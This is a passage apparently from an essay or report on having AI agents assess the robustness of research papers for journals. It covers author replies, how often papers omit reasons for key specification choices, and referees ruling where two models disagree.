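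More ambitiously, a journal editor could commission an AI assessment alongside the usual referee reports. The system would check that the main estimates can be reproduced and give referees a short list of choices that change the conclusion. Referees and authors would then decide which alternatives are appropriate. Journals would need consent and secure systems before sending unpublished data to a commercial AI company.

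Gao and Xiao think authors should have the right to see the assessment of their paper, point out errors and dispute the rulings before anyone names the paper or publishes a report on it. They have kept the ten assessed papers anonymous and the detailed reports confidential, which protects the authors but also prevents outsiders from checking the validator's reasons against the papers.

A reply could supply information the validator lacks. In the finance study, an agent identified the four to six choices that most threatened each claim, 1,855 in all. The papers didn't mention 42% of these choices and gave a reason or a check for only 7%. The validator therefore often ruled on a choice without knowing why the authors had made it. In the ten-paper assessment, when authors explained an important choice, the results often supported it.

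Authors are likely to challenge only the rulings that hurt them. Journals could reduce this problem by asking authors to comment on the options and the method of inference before any agent runs the specifications, and then allowing a second reply about errors. If the paper has been published, its authors would already know some of the results, but probably not most.

Human rulings need not take much time if people focus on the options where the models disagree. The two models differed on 113 matched options across ten papers, or about 11 per paper, and fewer than two per paper were outright reversals. An editor could ask a referee, or a small panel for a contested case, to rule on these disagreements and on any option that only one model proposed. Because models share errors, the referee should also check a random sample of the options the models agreed on.

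Some disputes will remain after everyone has given reasons, and for those the journal can publish the results under each ruling. A report on Paper H would then give the support share under randomization inference and under the bootstrap, along with the authors' defence of their method and the evidence that their specification finds an effect even when there is none.
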